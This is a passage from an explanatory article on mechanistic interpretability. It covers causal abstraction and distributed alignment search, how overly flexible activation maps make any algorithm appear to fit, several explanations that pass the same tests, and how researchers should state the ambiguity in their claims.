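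Copying either unit alone gives neither 13 nor 12. S is the average of the two units, and copying that average while keeping their difference the same gives the predicted 13.

Distributed alignment search (DAS), the method behind the disputed patches in GPT-2, looks for such combinations automatically. It keeps the network's weights fixed and learns a rotation of one layer's activations. At each training step, it rotates the activations from the base and source runs, copies a few of the rotated coordinates from source to base, reverses the rotation and runs the rest of the network. It then adjusts the rotation to bring the output closer to the high-level model's prediction. The usual score is interchange intervention accuracy, the share of test pairs for which the patched network gives the predicted answer.

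In 2021, Geiger and colleagues found that a BERT model trained to judge logical inferences matched parts of a high-level model of the logic, while a simpler LSTM did not.

Feucht and colleagues used the method to compare two accounts of how Llama answers the month questions. Llama represents the months in a circle, so it might find the answer by moving six places around it. Or it might add 6 and 8 to get 14, then convert 14 to February. The researchers patched activations from month questions into ordinary addition problems. If the activations contained only a position on the circle, questions with sums of 9 and 21 should have had the same effect, since both answers are September. Instead, the two kinds of question made the model write different numbers. In over 60% of cases the model wrote the predicted sum or that sum plus 100, and it never wrote a month. This is strong evidence that Llama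 adds the numbers rather than moving around the circle, although the addition account fails to predict a sizeable minority of the results.

### When the map is too flexible

DAS allows only rotations, but the definition of causal abstraction has no such limit. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, studied what happens if any reversible map of a layer's activations is allowed. They proved that any algorithm for a task is then an abstraction of any network, under five assumptions:

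1. The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
2. In every layer, different inputs give different activations.
3. In every layer, each possible output has some activations that lead to it.
4. The network has enough layers and units to match the order of the algorithm's steps.
5. The network solves the task.

The theorem covers interventions that use values produced by actual inputs, as interchange interventions do.

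A flexible enough map from a network's activations to an algorithm's variables can act as a lookup table. Every input has its own activations, which identify it, so the map can assign whatever value the algorithm's variable would have for that input. After a swap, the map can produce activations that lead to the answer the algorithm predicts. The match is then perfect, but it comes from the map and is little evidence of how the network works.

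The second assumption fails for the made-up network with two hidden units, because (1, 2, 3) and (2, 1, 3) give the same activations. No map, however flexible, could recover b + c from them, so the account that starts with T = b + c would fail. Transformers seem to discard much less information. Sutter and colleagues show that the assumption almost surely holds for a transformer with random weights, if its numbers have unlimited precision. The third assumption can fail in principle for models with large vocabularies, but in practice language models seem able to produce every token.

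The experiments went further than the theorem by including networks that can't do the task. Sutter and colleagues used Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters and the task of choosing between two names. Their algorithm records in one intermediate variable whether the first or the second name is repeated, then outputs the other name. Only the models with 160 and 410 million parameters learned the task. Yet with a small reversible neural network as the map, the algorithm matched untrained models of every size perfectly. It also matched the two smaller trained models, though less well.

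In another test, a small network had to judge whether two pairs of vectors had the same relation, with the vectors equal in both pairs or unequal in both. With rotations, accuracy for the intermediate comparisons fell sharply in the third layer, as if the network had already used them. With the flexible map, accuracy was close to perfect in every layer, and even an untrained network reached over 80%. Accuracy for one algorithm, which starts by copying the first vector, stayed near 50% with every kind of map. Sutter and colleagues suspect that their flexible map was still too weak for this algorithm, so a perfect map can exist but be hard to find.

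### Restricting the map and testing it on new inputs

One response is to allow only rotations. In the largest Pythia model, the accuracy of the best rotation rose during training roughly as the model learned the task. The model began to learn the task at around step 3,000, but the flexible map was almost 100% accurate from the start of training. The rotation's accuracy therefore seems to depend on something the model has learned.

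But allowing only rotations assumes that networks store each variable in a linear subspace of their activations, and researchers have found apparent exceptions. Rotations also sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, which suggests that a rotation can partly learn the task itself. Rotations can activate dormant pathways, as in the dispute over GPT-2. Sutter and colleagues are inclined to believe the linear assumption holds for the name task, but say they can't justify this formally.

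Testing the map on material that differs from its training data also helps. The flexible map did poorly on sentences with names that had not appeared in training, as a lookup table would. But it did generalize to new sentences with familiar names, so a standard test set would not have revealed the problem.

Another sensible check is to run the same search on an untrained copy of the network. If the algorithm fits that copy equally well, a high score on the trained network is weak evidence that training produced the algorithm.

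Researchers can also train a new network to have a desired causal structure. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) does this by including interchange interventions in the training objective. This doesn't help explain a model that already exists.

### Several explanations that pass the same tests

Restricting the map doesn't guarantee a single answer. An explanation is identifiable if the evidence and the stated assumptions leave only that explanation, or a known set of equivalent ones. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, examined this in networks small enough to search for all the candidate explanations. One of their examples is XOR, a logical function that is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. They found four kinds of ambiguity:

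- Several different circuits could reproduce the network's behaviour.
- One circuit could have several interpretations.
- Several algorithms could match the network under interchange interventions.
- One algorithm could match several different parts of the activation space.

Another made-up adding network shows how two algorithms can both pass. This one keeps a, b and c in three separate units and adds them in a single step. The base is again (1, 2, 3) and the source (4, 6, 5). To test the first algorithm, a researcher replaces a + b with the source's value and divides the change equally between the first two units. The activations become (4.5, 5.5, 3) and the output is 13, as predicted. To test the second, the researcher does the same for b + c, using the last two units. The activations become (1, 5, 6) and the output is 12, also as predicted.

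Both accounts would score 100% on every pair of inputs, using only patches that DAS could find. Yet the network computes neither a + b nor b + c as a separate step. A researcher who tested only one account would see a perfect score and could easily conclude that the network works that way.

We can't infer from small networks how many rival explanations a large one has, but large networks have more units and more redundancy, so there is little reason to expect fewer. *On the Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) finds a related problem in full-sized models. A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to a model's activations to change its behaviour, such as making it more polite. The paper proves that, under realistic conditions, a model's behaviour doesn't determine a unique steering vector. In its experiments, adding perturbations at right angles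 to the original vector left the effect nearly unchanged. Extra assumptions, such as sparsity or agreement across several settings, can make the vector identifiable.

Sun and Toneva (2026) argue in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* that the field lacks a precise notion of a valid interpretation. They study whether two models share an interpretation, which is a different problem from finding the correct interpretation of one model.

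### Finding where an account fails

An accuracy of 78% could mean that an account is slightly wrong everywhere, or that it is right for some inputs and wrong for others. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (Li, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to distinguish these cases. The method takes inputs that the model answers correctly and patches between every pair in both directions. It links two inputs if the account predicts both results, then searches for large groups in which at least 98% of the pairs are linked.

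One study trained GPT-2 small to evaluate formulas of the form (A and B) or C, and tested the account that an early position in the text carries the final answer. The account was about 78% accurate. The method found a large group of inputs for which the account worked, and in most of them "A and B" was false. In those cases the answer equals C, so the position probably carried C and not the final answer.

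Li and colleagues then added "A and B" to the high-level model as a separate variable and repeated the procedure. This recovered the whole sequence of steps, in which the network first combines A and B, then combines the result with C. The formula (A or C) and (B or C) always gives the same answers, but the interventions indicated that the network doesn't compute them that way.

The method was also applied to existing accounts of two larger models. According to the account of Gemma-2 2B, the model finds a fact in a list of ten similar statements by using the statement's position. Only 24% of all pairs were linked. The account worked mainly for the first three statements and the last one, and mostly failed for the six in between. In Llama-3.1-8B, a set of directions meant to represent the language spoken in a city had an accuracy of only 14.3%, but reached about 98% within groups of mostly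 English-speaking and mostly Spanish-speaking cities. The directions separated a few large groups of cities without representing language in general.

Selecting the inputs for which an account works will always make it look better. To check that the groups were real, Li and colleagues trained classifiers to predict which group a new input belonged to. For Gemma, the account was 90% accurate on new inputs selected by the position of the statement, and 98% accurate on those selected using the model's internal features. The features therefore contain information about where the account applies that position alone does not provide. A researcher must still propose the account, and Li and colleagues tested the method mostly on accounts with a single variable.

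### Looking for an account without proposing one

Saulus and colleagues try to learn the high-level model from the activations alone. Their method assumes that neurons influence one another through a small number of hidden factors. For each factor, at least one neuron must affect that factor and no other, and the factor must affect at least one neuron that no other factor affects. Under these and some standard assumptions, only one graph fits the activations, apart from the order in which the factors are listed.

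The values of the factors are harder to determine, because relabelling the values changes nothing observable. If the neurons combine linearly to form each factor, its values are fixed except for their scale and zero point. Without such an assumption, the values are much more ambiguous.

In six sets of simulations with known factors, the average correlation between the learned and true factors ranged from 0.73 to 0.93. Random mixtures of the true factors also had correlations of 0.64 to 0.70 with the true factors, so the lower scores are weaker evidence that the method recovered them than they appear.

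Saulus and colleagues also trained five small networks to recognize numbers divisible by 6. A person would check for divisibility by 2 and 3. One of the learned factors had an average correlation of 0.80 with divisibility by 2. Divisibility by 3 matched much more weakly, at 0.32 on a measure that also detects nonlinear relationships. Irrelevant properties, such as divisibility by 7, reached at most 0.14 on the same measure. The method may have missed divisibility by 3, or the networks may have solved the problem another way, and researchers can't tell which from this experiment. They also have to tell the method how many factors to look for, which they are unlikely to know for a large language model.

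### What a claim should specify

Joshi and colleagues argue that researchers should accept some ambiguity but state it. A claim about a network should name the quantity it concerns, the interventions that would reveal that quantity, and the explanations that the evidence can't tell apart. They compare such explanations to two iron filings, one magnetized and one not, that look and weigh the same and can only be told apart with a magnet.

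How precise an explanation needs to be depends on its purpose. Joshi and colleagues suggest that steering a model may only require finding the right group of directions, whereas editing one piece of knowledge requires separating the individual directions within that group.

The wording of many papers hides such ambiguity. Most of the possibly overstated claims that Joshi and colleagues examined in their pilot study were one rung too high on Pearl's ladder. In a typical example, a paper finds a circuit by patching and calls it "the circuit", which can suggest that no other exists. Of all the claims examined, 12.4% were two rungs too high.

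The problem was about as common in abstracts (53.3% of claims) as in the rest of the papers (52.9%), so brevity alone doesn't explain it. It was most common in papers that search for circuits (64% on average) and least common in papers about applications (35%). These figures are uncertain because some categories contained only a few papers. The 95% confidence interval for the overall rate of 53.5% runs from 44% to 63%. The study measured how readers could interpret the wording, not whether the findings were correct.

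### Is usefulness enough?

Some researchers doubt that they need a unique explanation. Joshi and colleagues describe a pragmatic position, set out by Neel Nanda and colleagues in 2025, that researchers should choose practical test tasks on which success would mean progress towards their real goal, then judge methods by how well they do on those tasks. An explanation that helps someone detect dishonest answers, for example, would be good enough even if other explanations fit equally well. Méloux and colleagues also consider whether an explanation only needs to let people predict and control a network.

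A method can score well on internal measures, such as how accurately it reconstructs activations, without explaining much about the model. Judging methods by their success on a test task avoids this problem, but Joshi and colleagues reply that such success matters only if it carries over to the real goal. They cite classifiers that stopped working on new kinds of data, and edited facts that reverted when someone rephrased the question. Success carries over reliably only if the tests rule out explanations that would do equally well on the test task but fail later.

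The two positions are closer than they seem. The pragmatic view is right that rival explanations can be harmless if they agree about every case that matters to the user. In the last adding network, someone who only wants to raise the output by 7 could rely on either account, since adding 7 to a + b or to b + c has the same effect. But if the second unit failed and output zero, someone who believed that it held a + b would expect the network's output to be c. The output would actually be a + c, because the unit held only b. A perfect score on interchange interventions would not have revealed this mistake, since none of those interventions switched off a single unit.
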